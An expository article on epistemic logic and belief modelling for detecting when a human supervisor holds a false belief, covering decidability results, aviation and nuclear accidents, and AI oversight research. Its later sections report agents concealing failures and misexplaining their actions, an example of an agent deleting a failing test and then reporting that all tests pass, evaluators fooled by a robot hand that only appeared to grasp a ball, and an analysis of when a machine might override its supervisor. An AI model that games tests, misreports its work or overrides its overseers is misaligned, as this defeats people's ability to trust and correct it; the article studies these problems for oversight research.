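*Temporal Monitoring of Agent Beliefs Under Uncertainty with Subjective LTL* (Herd, Kelly and Stolle, 2026) proposes a way to monitor such opinions over time. LTL, or linear temporal logic, describes sequences of moments with operators such as "always" and "eventually". Subjective LTL assigns an opinion to each basic statement at each moment, instead of making it true or false as ordinary LTL does. The monitor merges the opinions from successive moments using a fusion rule that the designer chooses. It reports that a property is satisfied or refuted if the merged opinion crosses a threshold, and reports an inconclusive result otherwise. The amount of computation grows only in proportion to the length of the record and the size of the formula.

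Herd and colleagues tried three fusion rules on two artificial records of 80 moments each, with a belief threshold of 0.8. In one record, evidence for an obstacle in front of a vehicle builds up and then fades. All three rules eventually detected the obstacle, but at different times, the slowest at moment 55. In the other record, strong evidence that the situation is safe dips briefly, as it might after a camera system's misclassification. Two of the rules gave the result that the situation had always been safe, and the third gave the opposite result. Herd and colleagues recommend no default rule, because each suits a slightly different question. But a designer who cannot say which question matters will get a result that depends on an arbitrary choice of rule. In these trials they also counted "always safe" as refuted whenever belief fell below the threshold, even without evidence of danger.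 This treats a lack of information the same way as evidence of danger, although subjective logic was designed to distinguish them.

Their method monitors a machine's own opinions, which the machine can read directly. To apply it to a supervisor, a designer could include the statement "the operator believes the valve is closed" and give the machine an opinion about it. A false belief is then the conjunction of that statement and "the valve is open". Subjective LTL computes a conjunction by multiplication, which treats the two statements as independent. If each has a probability of 50%, the result is 25%. But if the operator always believes a lamp that shows the valve's position, the real probability would be zero when the lamp is always right and 50% when it is always wrong. The machine would therefore still need a model of how the operator's beliefs depend on the display.

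### Some valve or this valve

Suppose that a plant has three relief valves, A, B and C, and that an operator who hears the sump alarm is certain that exactly one has stuck open but has no idea which. Their belief arrows lead to three worlds, with a different valve stuck in each. Every one of these worlds contains a stuck valve, so the operator believes that some valve is stuck. But no single valve is stuck in all three, so there is no valve of which the operator believes that it is stuck. In symbols, with ∃*x* for "there is an *x* such that":

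- B ∃*x* *Stuck*(*x*): the operator believes that some valve is stuck. This is true.
- ∃*x* B *Stuck*(*x*): there is a valve that the operator believes is stuck. This is false.

This is the *de dicto*/*de re* distinction, applied to belief instead of awareness. The operator can identify which backup valve to close only with the *de re* belief.

Suppose that valve A is stuck but the operator is certain that only valve B is. "Some valve is stuck" is true, and the operator believes it. A monitor that tracked only this statement would find no error while the operator closed the wrong backup valve and the leak continued.

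If the list of valves is fixed, ordinary propositional logic can express this distinction. The designer writes a separate statement for each valve, so "The operator believes that some valve is stuck" becomes B(*a* ∨ *b* ∨ *c*), and the *de re* version becomes B *a* ∨ B *b* ∨ B *c*. This works less well when the objects change, as they do for an air traffic controller, and it fails for quantities with infinitely many values. Everyone in the control room at Three Mile Island believed that the pressure had some value, B ∃*n*(*pressure* = *n*). Someone who had not looked at the gauge had no particular number in mind, so ∃*n* B(*pressure* = *n*) was false of them. D4L can represent altitudes because its variables stand for real numbers, but it was designed for quantities, not for picking out one valve among many.

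First-order modal logic handles both by combining K and B with names, predicates and quantifiers such as "some" and "every". The formula ∃*x* B *Stuck*(*x*) is true if some object in the actual world is stuck in every world the person considers possible. The modeller therefore has to decide which objects exist in each world. If every world contains the same objects, then anyone who believes of each valve that it is closed also believes that all the valves are closed. This is one version of the Barcan formula. It is wrong for a trainee who correctly believes that valves A, B and C are closed but mistakenly thinks there is a fourth valve, which is open. To represent this mistake, the modeller must let different worlds contain different objects.

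Epistemic logic can represent a mistaken identity only if a description can refer to different objects in different worlds. The captain of Copa 201 apparently thought that the display was showing the backup instrument's readings when it was still showing the faulty ones. "The instrument feeding my display" and "the faulty instrument" therefore described the same instrument, but the captain would have called the first reliable and the second unreliable. If both descriptions refer to the same object in every world, the logic gives the captain contradictory beliefs.

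Adding quantifiers makes automatic reasoning much harder. No algorithm can determine the validity of every first-order formula, even without K or B. An algorithm does exist for ordinary first-order logic if every predicate describes a single object, as "stuck" does, rather than a relation, as "feeds" does. But Saul Kripke showed in 1962 that adding modal operators makes this case undecidable too. Frank Wolter and Michael Zakharyaschev identified decidable fragments in 2001. Their main restriction is that a formula inside a modal operator may refer to at most one object from outside it. This permits "there is a valve that the operator believes is stuck", but not "there are two instruments that the operator believes agree".

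Researchers have also begun to combine quantifiers with planning. A 2020 paper on first-order epistemic planning by Occhipinti Liberman, Achen and Rendsvig, cited in *A Dual-Threshold Probabilistic Knowing Value Logic* (2026), uses a term-modal logic that allows quantifiers over people as well as things. It can therefore express "someone on the crew believes that the valve is closed". For most monitors, though, it is still more practical to use a fixed list of equipment with one statement for each item.

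### Checking a model and updating it

Model checking determines whether a formula is true at a given world in a given model, which is easy for formulas without events. A program works up from the smallest parts of the formula, labeling each world with the parts that are true there and following each arrow at most once per part. For a model with 1,000 worlds and 10,000 arrows and a formula with ten parts, it needs roughly 110,000 steps. The Three Mile Island model has two worlds and two belief arrows, so checking B(*closed*) ∧ ¬*closed* takes only a handful.

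DEL is harder because its formulas can also describe what will be true after an event. If every action has two events that can happen anywhere, each product update doubles the number of worlds. After 20 actions, a single world has become 1,048,576. Aucher and Schwarzentruber (2013), in *On the Complexity of Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, worked out how hard the main problems are. Their results also cover satisfiability, which asks whether a formula is true in any model at all:

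| Logic | Model checking | Satisfiability |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic logic without events | Polynomial time | PSPACE-complete |
| With public announcements only | Polynomial time | PSPACE-complete |
| DEL with event models | PSPACE-complete | NEXPTIME-complete |

The work needed to solve a polynomial-time problem grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. PSPACE-complete problems need only a polynomial amount of memory, but all known algorithms for them can take exponentially long. Aucher and Schwarzentruber's algorithm saves memory by exploring one path through the events at a time instead of building the large model. NEXPTIME-complete problems are harder still, and no polynomial-time algorithm can solve them.

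*On the Computational Complexity of Model Checking for Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (de Haan and van de Pol, 2018) shows that model checking in DEL is PSPACE-hard even with only two people, S5 models and events that change no facts. One person is enough if the model leaves open which world or event is the actual one.

These are worst cases that a monitor rarely encounters. It can update its model after each event and check a formula in the updated model, as the software on Pepper did. The model stays small if the program merges worlds that satisfy the same formulas. Symbolic methods go further by describing a set of worlds with one compact formula instead of listing them. *Comparing State-Representations for DEL Model Checking* (2025) compares several ways of storing models.

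### Why epistemic planning is undecidable

A machine that wants to correct a false belief has to search for actions that will do so. Thomas Bolander and Mikkel Birkegaard Andersen proved in 2011 that epistemic planning in DEL is undecidable, which means that no program can determine, for every planning problem, whether a plan exists. Bolander (2020), in *Epistemic Planning*, explains the idea with a puzzle about two generals who must attack at the same time and can communicate only through a messenger, whom the enemy may capture:

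1. General A has decided to attack at dawn. General B does not know this, so there are two worlds, one with the attack and one without.
2. The messenger reaches B, who now knows. But A cannot rule out that the enemy captured the messenger, so there are three worlds in a chain.
3. B sends the messenger back with an acknowledgement, which arrives. B cannot be sure of that, so the chain grows to four worlds. Every further message that gets through adds another world.
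4. A different action shortens the chain by one world, by making "A will attack" false in the last world where it was true.
5. The length of the chain therefore works as a counter that actions can raise and lower. A machine with two such counters, which can also test whether each is zero, can carry out any computation.
6. Let the goal be that this machine stops. A plan exists exactly when the computation ends, and Alan Turing proved that no program can always determine whether a computation will end.

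The proof depends on beliefs about beliefs that can be nested to any depth, because each message adds another level of "A knows that B knows that A knows". The proof also requires actions whose preconditions refer to what people know, since step 4 affects only worlds where B does not know that A will attack.

Researchers therefore looked for restrictions on preconditions that would make planning decidable. In the talk *From Dynamic Epistemic Logic to Socially Intelligent Robots*, Bolander (2023) listed one remaining open case, in which actions change no facts and their preconditions mention what people know about facts, but not what they know about each other's knowledge. *An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem* (Achilleos, 2026) proved that this case is undecidable too. The proof uses a puzzle about dominoes with a string of symbols on each half. The task is to lay dominoes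 in a row, repeating any of them as needed, so that the top and bottom halves spell the same string. Emil Post showed in the 1940s that no program can always tell whether this is possible. In Achilleos's version, the first stage of a plan adds dominoes by extending two chains of worlds, one for the top string and one for the bottom. The second stage deletes matching symbols from the ends, and the plan succeeds if both chains disappear.

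### Restrictions that make planning possible

Planning becomes decidable if the designer restricts it in other ways:

| Restriction | Decidable? |
|---|---|
| Preconditions and effects mention only facts | Yes |
| Preconditions mention beliefs about facts, and actions may change facts | No |
| Preconditions mention beliefs about facts, and actions change no facts | No |
| The same, but with only one person, who has negative introspection | Yes |
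| Plans have a maximum length | Yes |
| No two events in an action can happen in the same world | Yes |

Negative introspection makes such a difference because it connects all the worlds that a person's arrows reach to one another, so that person can never be at the start of a long chain. An action that changes no facts can then only delete some of those worlds. A useful plan therefore needs no more steps than there are initial worlds, and Achilleos shows that the problem is NP-complete. KD45 includes negative introspection for belief, so this result applies to a machine that plans announcements to a single operator, as long as it doesn't need to consider what the operator thinks about anyone else's beliefs.

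Another way to make planning decidable is to restrict what people can know about each other's knowledge. *A Semantic Approach to Decidability in Epistemic Planning (Extended Version)* (Burigana, Felli and colleagues, 2023) adds an axiom to S5 stating that if one person knows that a second person knows *p*, then the second knows that the first knows *p*. This suits a team whose members act and communicate openly. It would often be wrong for a monitor, which might learn from an eye tracker that an operator has read a gauge when the operator doesn't realise the monitor knows this. Because the logic is built on S5, it also cannot represent false beliefs.

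Limiting the depth of beliefs about beliefs suits supervision better. *Depth-Bounded Epistemic Planning* (Bolander, Burigana and Montali, 2024) gives the planner a maximum depth *b*. After each action, the planner replaces its current model with the smallest one that gives the same truth value to every formula up to the required depth. If it finds no plan, it can increase *b* and try again. In the worst case the running time is a tower of *b* + 1 exponentials, but for a fixed *b* the growth comes mainly from the number of people and basic statements, both of which can be small in a control room. The 2025 version of the paper reports that its planner, DAEDALUS, performed better than an existing one, EFP 2.0, on several standard problems.

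A small bound on how deeply beliefs are nested is enough to correct a false belief. The operator's false belief, Bₒ *p* ∧ ¬*p*, has depth one, and the machine's belief that the operator is mistaken, Bₘ(Bₒ *p* ∧ ¬*p*), has depth two. Depth three would cover the operator's beliefs about whether the machine thinks they are mistaken. Correcting false beliefs therefore has little need for the unbounded nesting that makes planning undecidable.

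Feng and Lakemeyer (2026), in *Decidable Multi-agent Epistemic Planning*, also limit depth, but they give each person a separate theory of what actions do and what others think they do, so an operator's mental model can differ from the machine's. Their planner finds the shortest plan if one exists. It rewrites questions about the future as questions about the present without increasing their depth, but the rewritten questions can be very long. With five possible actions, a depth of two and a plan of four steps, the bound on length includes a factor of 5⁸, or 390,625. The depth limit also means that people can model only those who reason less deeply than they do, so two people who reason equally deeply cannot fully model each other.

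Limiting depth does not solve the problem of logical omniscience. In Feng and Lakemeyer's logic, people still believe every logical truth and every consequence of their beliefs, up to the maximum depth. In a model of Three Mile Island built with this logic, the operators would still deduce from the sump alarm that the valve was open. The logic is also propositional, and Feng and Lakemeyer leave a first-order version to future work.

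### Finding the right model

All these results assume that someone has already written the model. Feng and Lakemeyer object that DEL requires a complete description of the initial situation and of every action, which often takes expertise in modal logic and is difficult to automate. For a human supervisor, the number of possible models is itself a problem. In KD45, a person's beliefs about facts depend only on which worlds they consider possible, and there must be at least one. With *n* basic statements there are 2ⁿ combinations of facts, and so 2^(2ⁿ) − 1 possible states of belief:

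| Basic statements | Combinations of facts | Possible states of belief |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 15 |
| 3 | 8 | 255 |
| 5 | 32 | 4,294,967,295 |

A computer can check almost instantly whether an operator has a false belief in a given state. Finding out which state the operator is in is harder, and a faster computer would only partly help. A Therac-25 operator who trusted the screen and one who distrusted it but felt obliged to continue might have pressed the same keys, so the keystrokes would fit a model of either operator. A satisfiability algorithm could find a model that fits the observations, but it could not determine whether that model was the correct one.

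A designer can reduce the number of candidates by leaving out most statements, or by assuming that operators believe what their training and the display suggest. The results then depend heavily on the assumptions, which are most likely to fail when an operator is confused. Wang and Pinto point out that engineers can model machines because they design them, whereas models of people are rarely available and considerably harder to develop. Bayesian methods give each candidate a probability and revise it as the person acts, so they do not require a single right model. But they still need a list of candidates and an estimate of how a person with each set of beliefs would behave.

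## Could an AI tell that its supervisor is mistaken?

A machine that thinks its operator is mistaken about *p* believes that the operator believes *p* and that *p* is false, written Bₘ(Bₒ *p* ∧ ¬*p*). The machine's beliefs here are whatever its internal model treats as true. However well it reasons, the machine can hold this belief when *p* is true, in which case the operator is right and the machine is wrong about both *p* and the operator.

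### When each thinks the other is wrong

The model of Three Mile Island has two worlds: Stuck, where the relief valve is open, and Shut, where it is closed. We can add a computer with a sensor that indicates an open valve. The operator's belief arrows from both worlds still lead to Shut, while the computer's arrows from both worlds lead to Stuck.

1. The operator considers only Shut possible, so Bₒ(*closed*) is true at both worlds.
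2. The computer considers only Stuck possible, so Bₘ(¬*closed*) is true at both worlds.
3. At Stuck, the operator believes that the valve is closed when it is open. The computer considers only Stuck possible, so it believes that the operator is mistaken.
4. At Shut, the computer believes that the valve is open when it is closed. The operator considers only Shut possible, so they believe that the computer is mistaken.

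Both sets of arrows satisfy KD45. Since each party's arrows lead to the same place from either world, every statement about what they believe has the same truth value at Stuck and at Shut. The computer could therefore examine all its beliefs, including those about the operator, without finding out which world is actual. Like a person, it also cannot hold a particular belief while believing that belief is false.

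A machine can more easily establish that it disagrees with its operator than that the operator is wrong. If the operator believes *p* and the machine believes ¬*p*, one of them has a false belief, but the disagreement does not show which. To detect the operator's error, the machine must also know that *p* is false. In Stalnaker's logic, a machine that is mistakenly certain that *p* is false also believes that it knows *p* is false.

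A machine that uses probabilities can at least estimate who is more likely to be wrong. Suppose that its sensor gives a false reading once in 1,000 times and that its errors are independent of the operator's. The chance that the operator is the one who is wrong depends on how often operators make mistakes in that situation:

| Sensor is wrong | Operator is wrong | Chance that the operator is wrong, if they disagree |
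|---|---|---|
| 1 time in 1,000 | 1 time in 100 | 91% |
| 1 time in 1,000 | 1 time in 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 time in 1,000 | 1 time in 10,000 | 9% |

The sensor is 99.9% reliable in every row, but in the last row a machine that always trusted it would be wrong in about ten of every eleven disagreements. Averages can also mislead, because a failed sensor may keep giving false readings for the rest of the flight.

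### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX show what can happen when designers assume the machine is right. Lion Air flight 610 crashed after leaving Jakarta on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. Together they killed 346 people. Both aircraft had software called MCAS, which lowered the nose automatically when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air seemed high enough to risk a stall.

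The FAA (2020) explains in its *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* that MCAS relied on a single sensor for this angle, and that false readings from the sensor activated MCAS. The pilots could raise the nose again with a switch, but releasing the switch reset the software, which issued another nose-down command five seconds later. Each command moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, by a fixed amount, whatever its position. After several commands, the pilots could no longer compensate by pulling back on the controls.

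Evidence of the fault was available on board the Lion Air flight. The captain's sensor showed an angle more than 20 degrees higher than the co-pilot's, according to Fortune (2018). The 737 MAX had an alert for such disagreements, but the FAA found that it did not work unless the airline had chosen an optional display.

MCAS had no model of the pilots' beliefs, but adding one like DASL's would not have helped. Suppose an engineer had listed "the aircraft is not close to a stall" as the safety precondition for raising the nose. Each time the pilots raised it, the monitor would have attributed this belief to them and wrongly classified it as false. It would have treated their repeated corrections as mistakes, even though they were evidence that the sensor was wrong.

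The pilots were right that the nose should not be going down, but their understanding of the aircraft was incomplete. According to HeraldNet's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*, Indonesian investigators found that the flight manual and crew training did not mention MCAS. A pilot who had never heard of MCAS could not have had a false belief about it, but still needed to know what was moving the stabiliser.

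Boeing's redesign compares both sensors, allows only one nose-down command each time the angle becomes high, and limits the command so that pilots can overcome it. Curran, Kennings and Shin (2024), in *Analysis and Prevention of MCAS-Induced Crashes*, object that this gives the pilots the fixed priority that the software used to have. In their simulations, the original version could recover an aircraft that a pilot was stalling, but failed when the sensor was wrong. The new version handled a single faulty sensor but could not always recover from the pilot's error.

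They propose letting the software decide each case by checking its own evidence:

1. Estimate the angle in two ways, one from the aircraft's motion through the air and the other from a model of flight that uses lift, speed and altitude.
2. Keep the estimate only if the two methods agree.
3. Accept a sensor's reading only if it is close to the estimate.
4. Lower the nose if an accepted reading indicates a stall, and do nothing if no reading passes.

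This design can settle a disagreement without modelling the pilot's beliefs. But Curran and colleagues go too far when they say that two faulty sensors with similar readings will never mislead it. The estimates depend on other sensors, which can also fail. For example, taped static ports like those on Aeroperu 603 would distort the speed and altitude readings. The two estimates might then disagree, and the software would do nothing. That is the right response if the stall reading is false, but it would not help a pilot who really is stalling the aircraft.

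### Telling, asking and overriding

A machine that suspects a mistake can tell the supervisor, ask them a question or override them. The risks depend on which of them is wrong:

| Response | If the supervisor is wrong | If the machine is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tell | The supervisor can correct the mistake | The supervisor may adopt the machine's mistake |
| Ask | The answer may reveal the false belief | The answer may reveal the machine's mistake |
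| Override | The machine may prevent harm, but the supervisor may stay mistaken | The machine may cause the harm that the supervisor was preventing |

Overriding is the fastest option and needs no evidence about the supervisor's beliefs, but it requires the most confidence about the facts. Suppose wrongly overriding a supervisor is 20 times as bad as wrongly holding back. If *r* is the chance that the supervisor is wrong, overriding is better only when *r* is more than 20 × (1 − *r*), which means above about 95%. In the first row of the table of sensor errors, *r* is 91%, so the machine should not override, although it would still have good reason to speak up.

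A machine can protect its supervisor from some of its own mistakes by reporting its evidence instead of its conclusion. On the Lion Air flight, "you are close to a stall" would have been false, while "the two sensors differ by more than 20 degrees" would have been true. People tend to accept automated suggestions even when they are wrong, so a confident machine could create a false belief while trying to correct one. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists this tendency, called automation bias, among the obstacles to effective supervision.

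Asking the operator provides evidence about both halves of the formula. If the operator answers that the valve is closed, the machine learns what they believe. If they add that they are standing next to it, the machine also has a reason to doubt its sensor. But questions take time. According to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, Boeing followed official guidance in assuming that pilots would respond to a change in flight conditions within three seconds, and the Lion Air pilots took longer. With another nose-down command due every few seconds, a machine would have had little time to ask them anything. It could still treat a pilot's correction as an answer and not repeat the command without new evidence.

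### Inferring beliefs from a player's moves

When there is no time to ask, a machine has to infer the supervisor's beliefs from their behaviour. *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) presents a model called LaBToM that infers a player's beliefs this way in a game. The player walks through a maze to reach one of four gems, some of them behind locked doors whose keys are in closed boxes. An observer can see the player's moves, but not which gem they want or where they think the keys are.

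LaBToM judges English sentences about the player's beliefs in five steps:

1. A language model translates the sentence into a logical formula, and a grammar prevents it from producing an invalid one.
2. The program lists the possible goals, the possible contents of the boxes and the beliefs the player might have started with. Each of these beliefs divides three equal units of probability among the possible arrangements of keys. With four arrangements, there are 20 such beliefs.
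3. For each combination, the program calculates how likely the player's moves would be. It assumes that players usually choose efficient actions and rule out any arrangement that conflicts with what they have seen.
4. Bayes' rule converts these likelihoods into a probability for each combination.
5. The program uses these probabilities to calculate how strongly the moves support the formula.

The formulas use degrees of belief. A player "believes" a statement if they give it a probability of at least 75%, is "certain" of it at 95%, and thinks it "might" be true at 20%.

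As a simpler example of the inference, suppose a player is equally likely to think the key is in box 1 or box 2, and that players step towards the box they have in mind 90% of the time. After one step towards box 1, there is a 90% chance that the player thinks the key is there. After two steps, the chance is about 99%. If players followed their beliefs only 60% of the time, two steps would raise the chance to about 69%. Like DASL's axiom PR, the method depends on a link between belief and action, but here the link is a probability that researchers can estimate and adjust.

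Ying and colleagues tested LaBToM on 20 mazes. One group of people wrote sentences about what the player believed at the end of an animation and at its start. Two other groups, of 94 and 104 people, rated how likely a selection of these sentences were to be true. The researchers then measured how closely each model's scores matched the average ratings. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match, and 0 would mean no linear relationship:

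| Model | All sentences | Current beliefs | Initial beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaBToM | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| LaBToM without planning | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.07 |
| LaBToM assuming that all beliefs are true | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4o, best version tested | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, best version tested | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.14 |

The version that assumed the player already knew where the keys were did worst, so a model that leaves out false beliefs poorly predicts how people interpret behaviour. The comparison with language models is less informative, because both language models date from 2024 and the researchers chose LaBToM's probability thresholds to fit the same ratings used to test it. The best version of GPT-4o was also given people's ratings, for the other four sentences about the same maze.

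A more basic limitation is that the ratings are other people's guesses. The player was an animated character following paths the researchers chose, so it had no real beliefs to compare with the scores. The experiment shows that LaBToM interprets behaviour much as human observers do, but those observers could all misread a real supervisor in the same way. Ying and colleagues also acknowledge that the method does not scale easily to large sets of possible beliefs, and a control room has far more possible states than a maze with three boxes.

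### What an evaluator thinks the AI did

Supervisors also reveal their beliefs when they rate an AI's work. Developers use such ratings to train AI systems, which causes problems if the raters misunderstand what they saw. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which an AI was supposed to grasp a ball with a simulated robot hand. On video, the hand sometimes seemed to be holding the ball when it was only in front of it, and evaluators gave the AI good ratings. If the training program had accounted for the evaluators' beliefs, it could have treated those ratings as approval of grasping the ball.

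Lang and Forré describe behaviour by its features, such as whether a piece of code works. Each feature has an actual strength and a strength that the evaluator believes it has. The evaluator also gives each feature a weight, positive if they like it and negative if they don't. Two sums then matter:

- The true value of the behaviour is the sum of each weight times the actual strength of the feature.
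- The evaluator's rating is the sum of each weight times the believed strength.

The system receives only the ratings but needs the true values. Lang and Forré initially assume that it knows both sets of strengths, and perhaps some restrictions on the weights, but not the weights themselves.

In one of their examples, an evaluator reviews blocks of code. The table shows the strengths the evaluator believes each block has. Suppose the evaluator rates the blocks using weights of −5 for a security vulnerability, −2 for a syntax error, 1 for simplicity and 3 for validity.

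| Block | Vulnerability | Syntax error | Simplicity | Validity | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| D | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Block E also contains a vulnerability, which the evaluator has missed. Suppose first that the system has ratings only for B, C, D and E. The rating for E shows that validity has a weight of 3. The ratings for B and C then show that a syntax error has a weight of −2 and simplicity a weight of 1. But the evaluator has not noticed a vulnerability in any of these blocks, so the ratings would be the same whatever weight the evaluator gave to vulnerabilities. The system could conclude that the evaluator likes vulnerabilities and learn to produce them.

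Adding block A solves the problem. The evaluator noticed its vulnerability and rated the block −2, so the weight must be −2 − 3, or −5. The system can now calculate that the true value of E is −5 + 3, or −2, although the evaluator rated it 3.

Lang and Forré call the uncertainty that remains after all the ratings the ambiguity. They write it as Λ(ker(E) ∩ V), where E is the function that turns weights into ratings, not block E. The expression combines three parts:

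- ker(E) contains every change to the weights that would leave all the ratings the same.
- V contains the changes that the known restrictions on the weights allow.
- Λ calculates how a change to the weights would affect the true values.

A belief model is complete if the ambiguity is zero, meaning that every allowed change that preserves the ratings also preserves the true values. This is guaranteed if the actual strengths for every possible behaviour are a weighted sum of the believed strengths for behaviours that the evaluator has rated. For example, block E's actual strengths match those the evaluator believed block A had. The model can therefore be complete even if the evaluator misses many vulnerabilities, as long as they sometimes notice one.

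In practice, a system would not know exactly what an evaluator believes. Lang and Forré show that it can use a substitute belief model that covers the true one. A substitute covers the true model if, for any weights the evaluator might have, it has weights that produce the same ratings and the same true values. If the substitute is also complete, any of its weights that fit the ratings give the true values.

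The paper illustrates covering with a robot hand and a button in a grid of four squares. An evaluator watches from below, cannot tell the upper row from the lower one, and cares only about where the hand is relative to the button. The substitute model treats each of the 16 possible arrangements separately, but gives equal weight to pressing the button in arrangements that are rotations or reflections of each other. This model covers the evaluator's model and is complete. Without the equal-weight rule, it would still cover the evaluator's model but would not be complete, because it could give one arrangement a weight of 1 and its upside-down mirror image a weight of −1. The evaluator considers the two equally likely, so these weights would cancel out in every rating.

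To build such a substitute for a real evaluator, Lang and Forré suggest using the internal representations of a large AI model as the actual features. They suggest getting the believed features by prompting the same model to think like a typical evaluator, or by using an earlier, less capable version. They call this the most speculative part of their proposal, and the paper reports no experiments.

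The method also assumes that the machine is right about what happened. If it mistakenly found a vulnerability in a safe block that the evaluator had rated 3, it would lower the value to −2, overriding a correct judgement, possibly without the evaluator finding out. The model also gives a vulnerability a believed strength of 0 whether the evaluator is certain that the code is safe or has never thought about security. The difference does not affect the rating, but it would matter to a machine deciding how to explain the problem.

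### Language models and first-person beliefs

Supervisors who work with language models often state their beliefs directly. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) tested 15 models on KaBLE, a set of 13,000 questions about facts, beliefs and knowledge in 13 tasks. In one task, a user states a false belief and the model has to confirm that the user holds it. The models were right only 54.4% of the time, compared with 80.7% when the belief belonged to someone else.

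The published version, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), covers 24 models. GPT-4o's accuracy at recognising first-person beliefs was 98.2% when the belief was true but 64.4% when it was false, and DeepSeek R1's fell from over 90% to 14.4%. According to Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify ...*, the newest models in the study were more than 90% accurate at telling true statements from false ones. They were therefore better at establishing ¬*p* than at recognising that the user believed *p*.

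If a model denies that a user holds a belief because the belief is false, it is reasoning as if belief obeyed axiom T, so it could never detect a false belief. Some of the wrong answers may instead come from a model ignoring the question about belief and correcting the fact. That could be helpful in conversation, but a monitor would still have to record what the user believed. The models tested in both versions are now well behind the best available, so the scores are evidence of a weakness in older systems but don't establish what current ones can do.

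### People who supervise AI agents

AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks in several steps, have given many software developers a supervisor's job. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers rarely watched their agents work and mostly reviewed the results afterwards, often with the help of shortcuts:

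- If the agent's plan is good, its work will follow the plan.
- If the code passes its tests, it is correct.
- If a quick look reveals no problem, there is probably none.
- If the subject is unfamiliar, it is reasonable to trust the agent.

These rules can mislead a supervisor, as the rule "if the signal has gone out, the valve is closed" did at Three Mile Island. A developer may correctly believe that the code has passed its tests and wrongly conclude that it works. One developer gave two agents the same prompt and had more confidence in the result when they agreed. That is reasonable if the agents make independent mistakes, but less so if they run on similar models.

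The interviews do not show how often the rules lead to false beliefs, and a developer can use a rule without fully believing it. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe the shortcuts as compromises that let developers finish reviews in a reasonable time. Someone who accepts code after a quick look may suspect that it has faults but decide that they are not worth looking for. An agent that took the acceptance to mean the developer was certain about the code would repeat the mistake of assuming that people act only when they believe it is safe.

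A coding agent could have better evidence of its supervisor's beliefs than an autopilot, because much of the supervisor's work takes place on a computer. It could record what it displayed, which files the developer opened and what instructions they wrote. Suppose an agent deletes a failing test and then reports that all tests pass. A developer who reads the report but never opens the test file probably believes that the code passes the original tests. Like Sally's absence from the room, the unopened file is a sign that the developer may have missed the deletion.

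In this case, the agent could report the deletion without inferring anyone's beliefs. But reporting everything is often impractical, because agents produce plans, explanations and other outputs faster than people can review them, as Mitchell and colleagues point out. A belief model could help by picking out events that conflict with what the developer probably thinks.

Approvals are weaker evidence of what a supervisor believes. Many agents ask permission before they act, and Mitchell and colleagues describe how users who face repeated requests stop paying close attention to what they are approving. If someone approves every request regardless of what they believe, their approval is no evidence of their beliefs. Asking supervisors more questions to find out what they think could make the problem worse.

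The agent may also have caused the supervisor's false belief. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that agents sometimes give misleading accounts of their own reasoning or conceal failures. One developer in the Microsoft study estimated that 10% of the time, an agent was wrong about why it had done something, while sounding very confident. An agent that relied on its own inaccurate report would share its supervisor's mistake, and one that had concealed a failure could not be trusted to correct the resulting false belief.

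This is a reason to separate the monitor from the agent. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the layer where an AI system does its task from the layer where people oversee it. The oversight layer can have its own technology, such as automatic warnings. A monitor there could compare the agent's report with the files' change history. This would give it independent evidence of what the agent had done, but it would still have to infer what the developer believed.

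No deployed system appears to use epistemic logic to detect a supervisor's false beliefs, though companies do not publish everything they build. Robots such as Pepper have done something similar only in experiments. The redesigned 737 MAX warns its pilots when its two angle-of-attack sensors disagree, but it does not model what the pilots believe.
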